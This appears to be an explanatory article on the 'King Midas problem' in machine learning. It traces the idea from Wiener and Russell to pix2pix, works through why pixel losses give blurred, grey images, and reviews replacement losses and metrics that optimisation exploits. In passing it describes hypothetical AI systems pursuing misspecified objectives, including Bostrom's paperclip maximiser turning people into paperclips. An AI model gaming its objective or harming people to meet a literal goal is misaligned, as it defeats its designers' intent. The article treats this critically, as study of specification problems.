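# The King Midas problem in hand-designed loss functions

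## What is the King Midas problem in machine learning?

The King Midas problem arises when a machine follows its instructions exactly and the result is still not what its designer wanted. In machine learning, the instructions are usually a loss function, a formula that a person has normally chosen beforehand. The program adjusts itself to make the number this formula produces as low as it can. If the formula leaves out something the person cares about, the program can reach a low number and still produce results the person doesn't want.

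Loss functions came to be compared with King Midas's wish through *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), a paper better known as pix2pix, the name of its software. It concerns programs that turn one sort of picture into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph or a black-and-white photograph into a colour one. Isola and colleagues observed that these programs learned from examples automatically, but people still put a lot of manual effort into telling them what to minimise, and "just like King Midas, we must be careful what we wish for!" If a program is told to minimise the numerical difference between its predicted pixels and the true ones, its pictures tend to be blurry, because the safest prediction is an average of all the plausible pictures. They wrote that finding a loss function that produces sharp, realistic images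 was an open problem that generally takes expert knowledge.

### Losses, networks and training

An engineer might want a program that colours black-and-white photographs. Nobody can write down rules for this, because a coat that looks grey in the photograph could have been many colours. The engineer therefore uses a neural network, a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the photograph's brightness values and produces a colour for every pixel, but with random weights the colours are nonsense.

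Training sets the network's weights, using a set of colour photographs and a grey copy of each. The network colours a grey copy, and a second, much shorter formula compares the result with the original and returns a single number, the loss, which is large when the result is poor. The computer uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss slightly, makes the adjustments, and moves on to the next photographs. It goes through the whole set many times.

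In symbols, let x be a grey photograph, y its true colours, w the weights and f(x; w) the colours that the network returns. One common loss is

L(w) = average over all photographs of Σᵢ (f(x; w)ᵢ − yᵢ)²

where i runs over every colour value of every pixel. If the true value is 200 and the network returns 150, that pixel adds 2,500 to the sum; a return of 190 adds only 100. Training searches for the weights with the lowest L(w). Whatever the engineer hopes for in a good photograph can affect the search only through L and through the choice of photographs.

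Designing a loss by hand means writing that short formula yourself. Somebody chose to square the differences, though absolute differences would also have served, and to count every pixel equally, so that a large sky outweighs a small face. They also chose to treat the original photograph as the only correct answer, even though the car in it could just as well have been blue. Together, these choices determine what counts as a good colouring. Isola and colleagues observed that their field had stopped hand-designing the mapping from input to output but still hand-designed the loss. The formula above does not measure plausibility to a human observer, which they said is often the ultimate goal of colouring.

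An objective is any quantity that a system works to lower or raise. A loss is an objective to lower. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the system usually works to raise its objective, which a reward function supplies by scoring actions. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell writes the reward function as R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. His example is backgammon, where the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, depending on who won and by how much.

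That number measures nearly everything people want from a backgammon player, but for a coloured photograph the pixel loss is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an intended goal that may not be written down anywhere. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that designers need proxies because a learning algorithm requires an explicit mathematical function, and translating implicit preferences into one remains an unsolved problem.

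### From the sorcerer's apprentice to Midas

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a version of the King Midas myth to explain badly specified goals. In it, Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold. He gets his wish, but regrets it when his food and his daughter turn to gold.

The worry about machines is older than its connection with Midas. In 1949, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cited "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's horror story about three wishes, in a draft for the New York Times, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. The best-known statement of the worry is in Wiener (1960). *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* discusses checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers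 after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such machines could produce strategies faster than people could understand them, so Wiener urged that the purpose put into a machine be "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener illustrated the point with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns, with the genie and the fisherman from the *Arabian Nights*, and with the monkey's paw. The genie story doesn't fit well, because the danger comes from the genie's vow to kill whoever frees him, not from the wording of a wish. Midas does not appear in the article. The pairing of Wiener's warning with Midas seems to come largely from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. One of Russell's lecture slides puts Wiener's sentence beside the words "King Midas, c540 BCE".

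Wiener came closest to the modern idea of a loss in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book whose preface he dated August 1963. He wrote that a system learns if it transforms incoming messages into outgoing ones and changes its method of doing so to improve performance by a "criterion of merit". Magic, he wrote, grants what the wisher asks for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend", and he expected learning machines to be just as literal.

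Wiener also saw which tasks would cause trouble. The rules of a game define winning, so the criterion is easy to specify, but a criterion for good translation is harder. He suggested a test in which one machine translates English into Danish, a second translates the Danish back, and the final text must be recognisably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient, since two machines that copied the English unchanged would pass it. He doubted that linguistics would supply an adequate set of formal rules in the foreseeable future, and thought an expert human critic was a better hope.

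In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge in November 2014, Russell (2014) drew one moral from the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Two years later, in an interview reported by Conn (2016) in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, he called a machine's brilliant pursuit of a wrong objective "the old King Midas problem". The pix2pix paper dates from the same year. Isola and colleagues cite no source for their remark, so they were probably repeating a shared proverb rather than borrowing from Russell.

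The two uses overlap, however. In the AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, Russell extends the complaint well beyond robots. Statisticians minimise a loss function, control theorists minimise a cost function, and operations researchers maximise a reward function, but in each discipline the function is supplied from outside, with no theory of where it should come from. On this view, a blurry photograph and a runaway machine result from the same mistake. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) likewise compares AI designers to Midas, and treats their situation as what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which somebody delegates a task to an agent whose objective differs from their own.

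It is less clear how pessimistic the story should make us. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay on AI agents, stress that the gods did not cheat Midas, who could not list in advance every restriction his wish needed. Yet Russell easily improves the wish in Conn's article by having Midas point at an object and say a magic word before it turns to gold. Such a repair is easy once somebody has seen the failure, but foreseeing every failure is hard. Russell grants in the podcast that correctly specifying the full range of human concerns is possible in theory, though extremely unlikely in practice. A network that colours photographs needs far less than that full range, so his pessimism does not automatically apply to it.

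### Two ways of getting too much

The podcast 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Russell, sums up the myth as "we get too much of what we've asked for", which can mean two things.

One form of the King Midas problem is that the stated quantity overshoots what the designer wanted. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He wanted a sensible number of bottles, not the maximum.

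A wish can also go wrong by causing a harm that the request didn't rule out. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives exactly £200, as a payment from the factory where a machine has just killed his son. His wish left out the condition that his son should live. Midas suffers from both excess and omission, with more gold than he can use and nothing to eat. So do the people in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells as a modern Midas story. In it, a superintelligent program whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible ends up making them out of people.

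The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. A cap on output or an earlier halt would have saved the owner of the bottle factory, but capping the £200 would not have saved the son. The colouring network has both problems. Training keeps reducing the pixel error long after a viewer would have stopped noticing any improvement, and it may do so by reducing vividness, which the formula does not measure. In a 2014 comment, Russell made the general point that variables missing from an objective often end up at extreme values.

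There is also a large difference in stakes between the photograph and the paperclips. Wiener limited his warning to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete. Ordinarily, he wrote in *God and Golem*, we realise our wishes by feedback, comparing intermediate results with what we hoped for and turning back before it is too late. Engineers can still do this with image networks. If a photograph comes out drab, the engineer rewrites the loss, and the mistake has wasted only some computing time. This makes hand-designed losses a good place to study the problem, since the failures are visible and do little harm. But success in repairing them is weak evidence that we could repair systems whose failures nobody can inspect or reverse.

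### Three failures that look alike

A bad result does not by itself show that the objective was wrong. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists four problems with proxies: they are hard to specify, hard to optimise, brittle, and liable to unintended consequences. Specifying an objective badly is different from optimising it badly, and both are different from the system learning the wrong rule from its examples.

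Strictly speaking, the King Midas problem is that the objective is wrong, which researchers also call misspecification or outer misalignment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* isolates this problem with a thought experiment in which training satisfies its objective perfectly, with no limit on computation or on the functions the network can represent. Any remaining gap between the result and what the developer intended then comes from the objective. Blur would remain, because even the perfect minimiser of squared pixel error returns an average.

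Sometimes the objective is sound but training fails to optimize it well. The network may be too small, the examples may be too few, or the search may settle in a local optimum, where any small change to the weights makes the loss worse although better weights exist elsewhere. A comparison in the pix2pix paper shows how easily one could mistake this for a fault in the loss. Isola and colleagues trained networks to produce street photographs from maps that label each region as, for example, road, car or building. One network, an encoder-decoder, passed all information through a narrow middle layer. The other, a U-Net, had extra connections that carried detail around that layer. To test realism, they had a separate recognition program try to label every pixel of the synthetic photographs.

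| Loss | Encoder-decoder: pixels labelled correctly | U-Net: pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pixel error | 35% | 48% |
| Absolute pixel error plus a learned term | 29% | 55% |

Within each row the loss is the same, so the gap between the columns comes from the network and its training. Comparing the rows shows that the learned term appeared to harm the encoder-decoder but help the U-Net, so testing only one network would have given an incomplete picture. Isola and colleagues mention random variation between training runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but how well a loss works evidently depends on the network that minimises it.

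In the remaining case, the objective is right and training reduces the loss, but the system still learns something its designers did not intend. Russell describes an example in an interview with Kurt Andersen for Aventine. Researchers who examined object-recognition programs found that many did just as well when they saw only a few pixels around the border of a photograph and no part of the object. The programs had linked each object to a typical background. Penalising wrong labels was a reasonable objective, and the background rule satisfied it on the training photographs. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) notes that researchers sometimes use the term "inner alignment" for this mismatch between a well-specified objective and the behaviour that emerges.

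The distinction between a wrong objective and a wrongly learned rule is not perfectly sharp. Training lowers the loss on a particular set of photographs, while the designer cares about photographs in general, so someone who counts the training set as part of the objective could say that the objective was wrong in the background case too. In practice, the two problems need different fixes. Adding photographs of the same objects against many backgrounds would break the false link without changing the formula. Adding more photographs of the same sort would not fix the drab colours, because the formula rewards the network for returning the average.

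## Why does asking for small pixel error give blurred, grey pictures?

Many different originals could have produced the same black-and-white or shrunken photograph, so a network that minimises pixel error gets the lowest loss by predicting a compromise between them. The best prediction for each pixel is the mean of the plausible values under squared error, or their median under absolute error. Neither has to be a value that a real photograph would contain.

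### One uncertain pixel

Suppose a network has to restore a pixel whose brightness can run from 0 (black) to 100 (white). In 60% of the photographs that would give the network this same input, the pixel is black, and in the other 40% it is white. Nothing in the input separates the two groups, so the network returns the same guess, g, for all of them. Its average squared error is

0.6 × g² + 0.4 × (100 − g)² = g² − 80g + 4,000

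The slope of this curve is 2g − 80, which is zero at g = 40, where the average loss is 2,400. Guessing black gives an average loss of 4,000, and guessing white gives 6,000. The pixel is never 40, so the guess with the lowest average loss is always wrong, even though guessing black would be right more often than not. The guess of 40 wins because squaring penalizes large misses heavily. A miss of 100 gives a loss of 10,000, while the guess of 40 never misses by more than 60, which gives a loss of 3,600.

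The same thing happens with any set of plausible values. Write Y for the true value and μ for its mean. The error Y − g is the sum of Y − μ and μ − g. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(Y − μ)(μ − g), which averages to zero because the deviations of Y above and below its mean cancel. This leaves

average of (Y − g)² = average of (Y − μ)² + (μ − g)²

The first term on the right is the variance, which measures how widely the plausible values spread. In the example it is 2,400, whatever the guess. The second term is zero only when the guess equals the mean. Statisticians call this best guess the posterior mean. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) describe it as an average over all possible explanations of the input, weighted by how likely each one is.

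Absolute error gives a different answer. For any guess between 0 and 100, the average is

0.6 × g + 0.4 × (100 − g) = 40 + 0.2g

which is lowest at g = 0.

| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 48 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 60 |

In general, the median minimizes the average error because raising the guess by one unit adds one unit of error wherever the true value lies below the guess and removes one unit wherever it lies above. Raising the guess therefore lowers the average error as long as more than half of the plausible values lie above it, and stops doing so at the median. If black and white were equally likely, every guess from 0 to 100 would have an average error of 50, so a grey in between would score as well as black or white.

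So absolute error avoids the impossible 40 in this example, but only because the white photographs have no effect on the result until they make up half of the total.

### Why uncertain colours come out grey

Minimizing absolute error works less well for colour than for brightness, because grey lies in the middle of the colour range. Image software can record colour on a scale that runs, for instance, from green at the negative end through grey to red at the positive end. Suppose the colour of a scarf in a black-and-white photograph has a value of −50 (green) with probability 0.4, 0 (grey) with probability 0.2, and +50 (red) with probability 0.4. Guessing grey gives the smallest expected absolute error, even though the scarf is red or green with probability 0.8.

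A guess of grey, at 0, has an average absolute error of 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 40. A guess of red is off by 100 when the scarf is green and by 50 when it is grey, so its average error is 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 50, and a guess of green has the same average error. Grey is therefore the best guess, even though it is the least likely of the three colours. Squared error also favours grey, with an average of 2,000 against 4,500 for red or green. The median minimises absolute error, and it can be an unlikely value because it only needs to have at most half of the probability on either side.

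Isola and colleagues give this explanation for the drab output of networks that minimise absolute error. When they trained such a network to produce street scenes, its colours covered a narrower range than those of real photographs, and one bus came out grey. The researchers had not intended this, but grey gave the lowest expected error when the network could not tell what colour a bus should be.

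### From pixels to pictures

The same arithmetic blurs edges. Suppose a row of eight pixels crosses the boundary between a dark wall and a bright sky, and the boundary is equally likely to fall after the third pixel or the sixth.

| | Pixels 1–3 | Pixels 4–6 | Pixels 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary after pixel 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Boundary after pixel 6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Guess with the lowest squared error | 0 | 50 | 100 |

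The guess in the last row has a grey band between wall and sky that neither photograph contains. Each of its three grey pixels is off by 50 whichever photograph is the true one, so the total squared error is always 7,500. If the network instead guesses one of the two photographs, its error is 0 half the time and 30,000 the other half, for an average of 15,000. The grey guess therefore has half the average error of either photograph, even though it is never correct.

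A real edge can usually lie in many places, not just two. The best guess for each pixel is then 100 times the probability that the edge lies to its left, so brightness rises gradually across the stretch where the edge might be. Viewers see this gradual rise as blur, and the more uncertain the edge's position, the wider the blur.

With a single boundary like this one, absolute error can still give a sharp edge, placed at the median position. It does worse with fine detail. A black telephone wire, one pixel wide, might lie against a white sky in any of three positions with equal probability. Each of the three pixels is white two times out of three, so its median is white, and the best guess under absolute error is an empty sky. The empty sky is always wrong at one pixel, for an error of 100. Drawing the wire in one of the three positions gives an error of 0 when the position is right and 200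 when it is wrong, an average of about 133. The network therefore minimizes its expected error by leaving out a wire that is certainly there. Under squared error, the wire would become a pale smear three pixels wide.

These failures happen because the loss is a sum over pixels. The average loss is therefore the sum of each pixel's average loss, which depends only on how often that pixel takes each value, not on which values occur together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each black half of the time and white otherwise. The correct pictures would look different if the pixels always matched than if they always differed, but under squared error the best guess is mid-grey for both pixels in either case. Isola and colleagues call such losses unstructured because they treat each output pixel as independent of all the others once the input is known.

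In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) trace blur to squared error's assumption that the plausible values form a single bell-shaped cluster. They write that squared error works poorly when there are several separate clusters, as with the black-or-white pixel. A picture can also lose texture when each pixel's plausible values form a single cluster. For example, every pixel in a photograph of sand might plausibly have a brightness between 40 and 60. A value of 50 is plausible for any one of them, but a patch in which every pixel is exactly 50 looks like smooth card. Grass, hair and fabric lose their texture in the same way.

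*EnhanceNet* (Sajjadi, Schölkopf and Hirsch, 2016) shows the effect in a toy experiment. The pictures consisted of small bars, each two pixels long, some vertical and some horizontal. Shrinking the pictures turned every bar into a single pixel, so its direction was lost. A model trained on squared error to restore the originals drew the average of the two directions at every bar, and the result looked plainly different from any original. A sharp picture with bars in randomly chosen directions would pass for an original, but it had a higher pixel error than the blurred one.

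### Why better training doesn't help

People usually try to improve a poor network by making it larger, showing it more examples, or training it for longer. For the uncertain pixel, all three move the output towards 40. A badly trained network that returns 70 has an average loss of 2,400 + 30² = 3,300. Better training might bring the output to 45, for a loss of 2,425, and perfect training would bring it to 40, for a loss of 2,400. This remaining loss comes from information missing from the input, so more training on the same kind of input can't remove it.

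Blau and Michaeli ran a test that involved no training. They built images out of 100 small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, along with some blanks, and added random noise. Because they drew the small pictures from a known collection of 59,400, they could use the formula for the posterior mean to calculate the guess with the lowest possible squared error. The restored digits were still blurred and looked unlike anything in the collection, so the blur did not come from a network that was too small or a search that got stuck.

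A better network can still help by using clues that a weaker one misses. A network that recognises a fire engine from its shape can learn that fire engines are mostly red, and the odds of red for those pixels might shift from 60–40 to 95–5. The average then moves close to red, and the grey fades. But the clue has to be in the photograph, and a black-and-white picture of a scarf may contain nothing that reveals whether it was red or green.

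A network could avoid grey by picking one of the plausible values at random, but its squared error would be larger. For the uncertain pixel, it would return black 60% of the time and white 40% of the time, in line with their probabilities. Its average squared error would be 0.6 × 4,000 + 0.4 × 6,000 = 4,800, twice that of the grey guess. Blau and Michaeli prove that the factor is always two, for whole images as well as single pixels, when the random picks follow the true odds. The error doubles because the guesses vary as much as the true values do, and the two variances add. If a network began to produce realistic pictures in this way, further training on squared error would push it back towards the average.

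*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), a paper on restoring damaged images, still takes the posterior mean as the answer with the least squared error, and measures how much the error rises above that baseline when the restored images are made more realistic.

### Where the score and the viewer part

This would matter little if people liked the average. In 2016 two groups tested whether they did, using super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small picture and filling in the detail. Their networks are long out of date, but the results are still relevant here because both groups compared networks of the same design trained with different losses.

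Researchers in this field usually report pixel error as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). PSNR is calculated from the average squared error and rises as that error falls, so a network that minimises squared error also maximises PSNR. A drop of 3 dB means the squared error has roughly doubled.

In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), Ledig, Theis and colleagues shrank 350,000 photographs to a quarter of their width and height, which left one pixel in sixteen. They trained a network called SRResNet to restore the originals with the least squared error. A second network, SRGAN, had the same design and started from SRResNet's weights. Its loss instead compared images by the internal features of an image-recognition network and added a term from another network that learned to spot artificial images.

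They then asked 26 people to rate enlarged pictures from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The raters first saw crude enlargements as examples of a 1 and original pictures as examples of a 5. The test pictures followed in random order, and raters weren't told which method had produced each one. On the largest test set, which had 100 photographs, each method received 2,600 ratings.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | Average rating |
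|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest pixel | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic interpolation (a standard smoothing formula) | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| DRCN (an earlier neural network) | 27.21 | 2.12 |
| SRResNet | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | – | 4.46 |

SRGAN's pixel error was almost as bad as the crudest method's in the table, yet its pictures' ratings were more than halfway from SRResNet's to the originals'. Its PSNR was 2.4 dB below SRResNet's, which corresponds to about 75% more squared error. This is broadly what we would expect from the theory, since doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 dB. Blau and Michaeli observe that the most realistic super-resolution methods of the time all lost about this much PSNR.

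Apart from SRGAN, the seven methods that Ledig and colleagues tested rank in the same order by PSNR as by the raters' scores. Lowering pixel error had improved the pictures for years, and a researcher who looked only at those seven methods would have had good reason to trust PSNR. Adding more layers to SRResNet kept raising its PSNR, although the gains were shrinking. But moving from DRCN to SRResNet had raised the average rating by only 0.17, while changing the loss raised it by 1.27.

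The smaller test sets gave weaker results. On a set of 14 pictures, the average rating was 2.98 for SRResNet and 3.72 for SRGAN. On a set of five, the averages were only 3.37 and 3.58, and Ledig and colleagues could not identify a loss that was significantly better than the others.

The raters may have been judging attractiveness. A sharp picture of the wrong thing might well get a 5, and the designer of a restoration program presumably wants the right thing. A survey by Sajjadi and colleagues partly addresses this, because it showed people the original photograph and asked which of two enlargements looked more similar to it. The first came from a network trained on squared error, which had set a new record for PSNR. The second came from the same network design trained with a loss that rewarded realistic features and textures. People chose the second in 91.0% of 843 votes, collected from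 49 survey responses. On a standard set of 100 photographs not used in the survey, the second network had a PSNR of 24.93 dB, against 27.50 for the first and 25.96 for bicubic interpolation.

Sajjadi and colleagues also gave enlarged versions of 1,000 photographs to a program that names the main object in a picture. The program misidentified 44.9% of the enlargements from the squared-error network and 39.9% of those from the second network, compared with 26.0% of the originals. Part of the second network's loss came from a recognition program, which might have given it an unfair advantage. However, a version trained without that program, using squared error and a penalty for artificial-looking pictures, had an error rate of 40.7%. So the blurred pictures looked worse and had also lost detail that helps a program recognise objects.

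The blurred version won some votes, many of them on pictures of faces. The sharper network had been trained on few high-resolution faces, so it distorted them, and people notice small faults in a face. After Sajjadi and colleagues retrained it on faces, the results looked realistic but did not look like the people in the original photographs. In another picture, the sharper network invented detail by continuing a pattern of stripes across an area that was smooth in the original.

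The same problem arises in video prediction, since a moving object may go several ways. Mathieu and colleagues trained networks to predict the next frame of a video from the previous four. If two next frames are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which shows a faint copy of the object in each place. The blur gets worse further into the future because there are more possibilities. To predict a second frame, the networks also had to use their first prediction as input.

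The measurements by Mathieu and colleagues fit the explanation less well than their argument does. They tested the networks on 378 videos and scored only the parts of each frame that moved. For the first predicted frame, the network trained on squared error had a PSNR of 27.6 dB, lower than the 28.7 of one trained on absolute error and the 28.6 from repeating the last frame. A network whose loss combined several terms to encourage sharpness reached 31.5. They remark that this is odd, because PSNR is itself a measure of squared error. If the network trained on squared error had found the lowest squared error on these videos, no other network could have beaten it on PSNR.

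Something besides the loss must therefore have gone wrong, either in the search for good weights or in the move from the training videos to the test videos. The comparison was also uneven, because the best networks had extra training on larger patches of video. The experiment also had no human ratings, so it is poor evidence that low pixel error and good pictures don't always go together. The super-resolution studies are much better evidence.

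### When pixel error is good enough

The mean and the median cause trouble only when the plausible answers differ. If a pixel is white in 98% of the photographs that fit the input and black in the rest, the mean is 98 and the median is 100, and few viewers would notice either error. If only one answer fits the input, it is the best guess under both losses. Blau and Michaeli therefore analyze only tasks where no method can recover the original from the input without error.

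Isola and colleagues found such a difference when they ran their street-photograph task in reverse. Turning a photograph into labels is much less ambiguous than turning labels into a photograph, because a car gets the same label whatever its colour. A network trained on absolute pixel error alone labelled 86% of pixels correctly. The figure was 74% for a network trained only to produce output that a second network could not distinguish from real labels, and 83% for one trained on both losses. They concluded that pixel losses are mostly sufficient when the goal is less ambiguous.

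Ambiguity also varies within a single picture. Isola and colleagues note that pixel losses often capture the broad layout even when they blur the detail, so a smooth sky may look right while the lawn below it loses its texture. The blurred lawn accounts for much of what looks wrong in the picture, even though it adds little to the pixel error.

In some jobs the average may even be what the user needs. Ledig and colleagues warn that methods which invent fine detail may be unsuitable for medical images or surveillance, and the altered faces in the EnhanceNet experiment show why. In a security recording, a blurred face that nobody can identify is safer than a sharp, invented one that could lead viewers to identify the wrong person.

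## Can the designer repair the loss by adding or changing terms?

Replacing a loss that makes pictures grey and blurred sometimes solves the problem. Three researchers designed a colouring loss to prevent greyness, and their pictures fooled people more often than those of a network with a learned loss. Other new losses have fixed one fault but introduced another, and a theorem limits what any loss that compares the output with the original picture can achieve.

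### Predicting odds instead of one colour

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, changed the network's output to a probability for each of 313 colour bins at every pixel. The loss is, roughly, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct bin. Grey gave the lowest expected pixel error for the earlier scarf, which was equally likely to be red or green. Under the new loss, the network does best by returning the true odds of each colour, so training no longer pushes it towards grey.

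The picture still needs one colour per pixel. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean of the predicted colours gave a sepia tone, while the most probable colour was vivid but patchy, with red splotches on a bus. As a compromise, they raised each probability to the power 1/0.38, rescaled them to add up to 1, and then took the mean. This gives the most probable colour more weight. If a pixel is red (+50) with probability 0.6 and green (−50) with probability 0.4, the plain mean is +10, close to grey. The adjusted probabilities are about 0.74 and 0.26, which give a mean of about +24. But the scarf is as likely to be red as green, and the adjustment leaves equal probabilities equal, so the scarf still comes out grey.

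The new loss also gives rare colours more weight. Clouds, pavement, dirt and walls fill so much of most photographs that dull pixels would otherwise dominate. Each pixel's weight is proportional to

1 / (½ × p + ½ × 1/313)

where p is the share of training pixels with that colour, after some smoothing. If one shade of grey made up a tenth of all pixels and one shade of red almost none, a red pixel would count about 32 times as much as a grey one. This distorts the predicted odds. For a pixel that is grey nine times out of ten and red otherwise, the weighted loss is lowest when the network gives red a probability of about 78%.

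Zhang and colleagues tested the colours by showing people a photograph and a recoloured version of it for one second each, and asking which was the fake. Forty people judged each method. A perfect method would fool them half the time. Isola and colleagues later ran a similar test that included their own pix2pix network, whose loss has a learned term.

| Loss | Fooled people, original test | Fooled people, later test |
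|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 21.2% | 16.3% |
| Colour bins without rarity weights | 25.2% | – |
| Colour bins with rarity weights | 32.3% | 27.8% |
| Pixel error plus a learned term (pix2pix) | – | 22.5% |

So experts who understood one fault in one task wrote a loss that beat a general-purpose learned one. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison with pix2pix doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. In the original test, the first three networks shared a design. The gain from replacing squared error with unweighted bins was small enough to be chance, but the further gain from adding rarity weights was statistically significant. Squared error did worse partly because training failed to find better network weights. When Zhang and colleagues started the squared-error network from the weights of their finished network, it fooled people 23.9% of the time.

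A conventional accuracy score would not have shown the improvement. This score measures how close each predicted colour is to the original, with 100 for a perfect copy. The squared-error network scored 91.2, the full method scored 89.5, and colouring every pixel grey scored 89.1.

The new loss still treats pixels separately, and some of the remaining faults reflect this. Colours didn't always match across an object, and yellow blotches let viewers spot the fake colours in two pictures of trucks every time. The network also often confused red with blue and defaulted to sepia for complicated indoor scenes. The loss doesn't always transfer unchanged to other models. *Automatic Image Colorization with Convolutional Neural Networks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) uses the same 313 bins but drops the rarity weights because they disrupted training.

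### Comparing structure or features instead of pixels

Better colour odds do nothing for a blurred lawn. To deal with blur, researchers have tried to replace pixel error with measures closer to what people notice. The best known is the structural similarity index (SSIM), from 2004. It compares small patches of two pictures by their average brightness, their contrast and the way their pixels vary together. If patch 1 comes from the original and patch 2 from the network, then

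SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + k) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + k)

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two patches, and c and k are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and training tries to raise the score.

SSIM penalises a network for leaving out texture, but it can penalise misplaced texture even more. For example, a patch of sand whose pixels vary evenly between 40 and 60 has a variance of about 33. With k set to 9, a usual choice on a scale of 0 to 100, a smooth patch of the right average brightness scores 9 / (33 + 9), or 0.21. Realistic sand with the grains in the wrong places scores only about 9 / (33 + 33 + 9), or 0.12, because its covariance with the original averages zero. A network that can't recover the grains' positions therefore scores better by smoothing them away.

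Another approach compares pictures by what a trained network computes from them. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, took a network that somebody had already trained and used its internal responses, or features, for the comparison. If ψ(x) stands for the features of picture x, and x̂ is the network's version of x, the perceptual loss is

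‖ψ(x) − ψ(x̂)‖²

which is squared error again, but between features instead of pixels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) tests such distances against a large collection of human judgements about which pictures look alike. The features matched people's judgements far better than SSIM or PSNR did, and this held for networks of several designs. The same paper introduced a version called LPIPS:

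LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (mean squared difference in feature j of layer i)

The weights wᵢⱼ come from the human judgements, so LPIPS is already partly a learned loss.

### Good judges and bad targets

A measure can rank finished pictures well and still be a poor loss. The pictures used to check it contain only certain faults, such as blur or compression marks, but training can produce faults that nobody thought to include. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*.

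One study began with 17 measures of how closely a picture matches an original. For each measure, a computer started with random noise or a compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted it to improve its score against the original. All the scores improved substantially. With some measures the result matched the original, but with many others it looked worse than the starting picture. Those measures discard so much information that very different pictures can get the same score.

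Ding and colleagues then chose 11 measures, leaving out the worst performers, and used each to train a network for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging pictures and compressing them. Of the 44 networks, 43 scored better than all the others for the same task on the measure they were trained with, so the training had worked. Twenty-five people then compared the networks' pictures in pairs, with the original alongside.

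People often preferred the networks trained on plain absolute pixel error to those trained on more sophisticated measures. All 44 networks had started out on absolute error, so in those cases changing the loss had made the pictures worse than keeping it. A version of SSIM that works at several scales, called MS-SSIM, gave no significant improvement over absolute error on any task, although it predicts people's ratings of existing pictures much better. The faults varied with the measure:

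| Measure used as the loss | What it mainly compares | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, MS-SSIM | Pixels, or local brightness and contrast | Blur |
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | The strength of local edges | Ripples beside edges |
| MAD | Simple statistics of filtered versions of the picture | White dots |
| VIF | How much information from the original survives | Exaggerated contrast |

GMSD's formula has an obvious loophole. The metric scores a picture by how much the error varies from place to place, so a picture that is equally bad everywhere gets a perfect score.

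VSI matched human ratings better than LPIPS but worked worse as a loss, so choosing a loss by its agreement with ratings would have been a mistake. On a standard collection of 3,000 distorted pictures, VSI had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.89, the highest of the ten measures for which Ding and colleagues give figures. LPIPS came ninth, at 0.67. As losses, LPIPS produced some of the best pictures in three of the four tasks, while VSI produced ripples.

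Measures based on features were therefore a real improvement. LPIPS and a similar measure called DISTS did best on every task except removing noise, where they sometimes left noise in smooth areas as if it were texture. Ding and colleagues designed DISTS, but LPIPS, which they did not design, did nearly as well. Blau and Michaeli also noticed crosshatched patterns in the output of two image-enlargement networks trained on feature losses. Which faults appear may depend on the network and the training method, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

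### A limit on every comparison with the original

Blau and Michaeli proved that a better distortion measure, meaning a loss that compares an output with one reference answer, would still have one fault. When the input leaves the original uncertain, no such measure can be relied on to make the most accurate pictures realistic as well.

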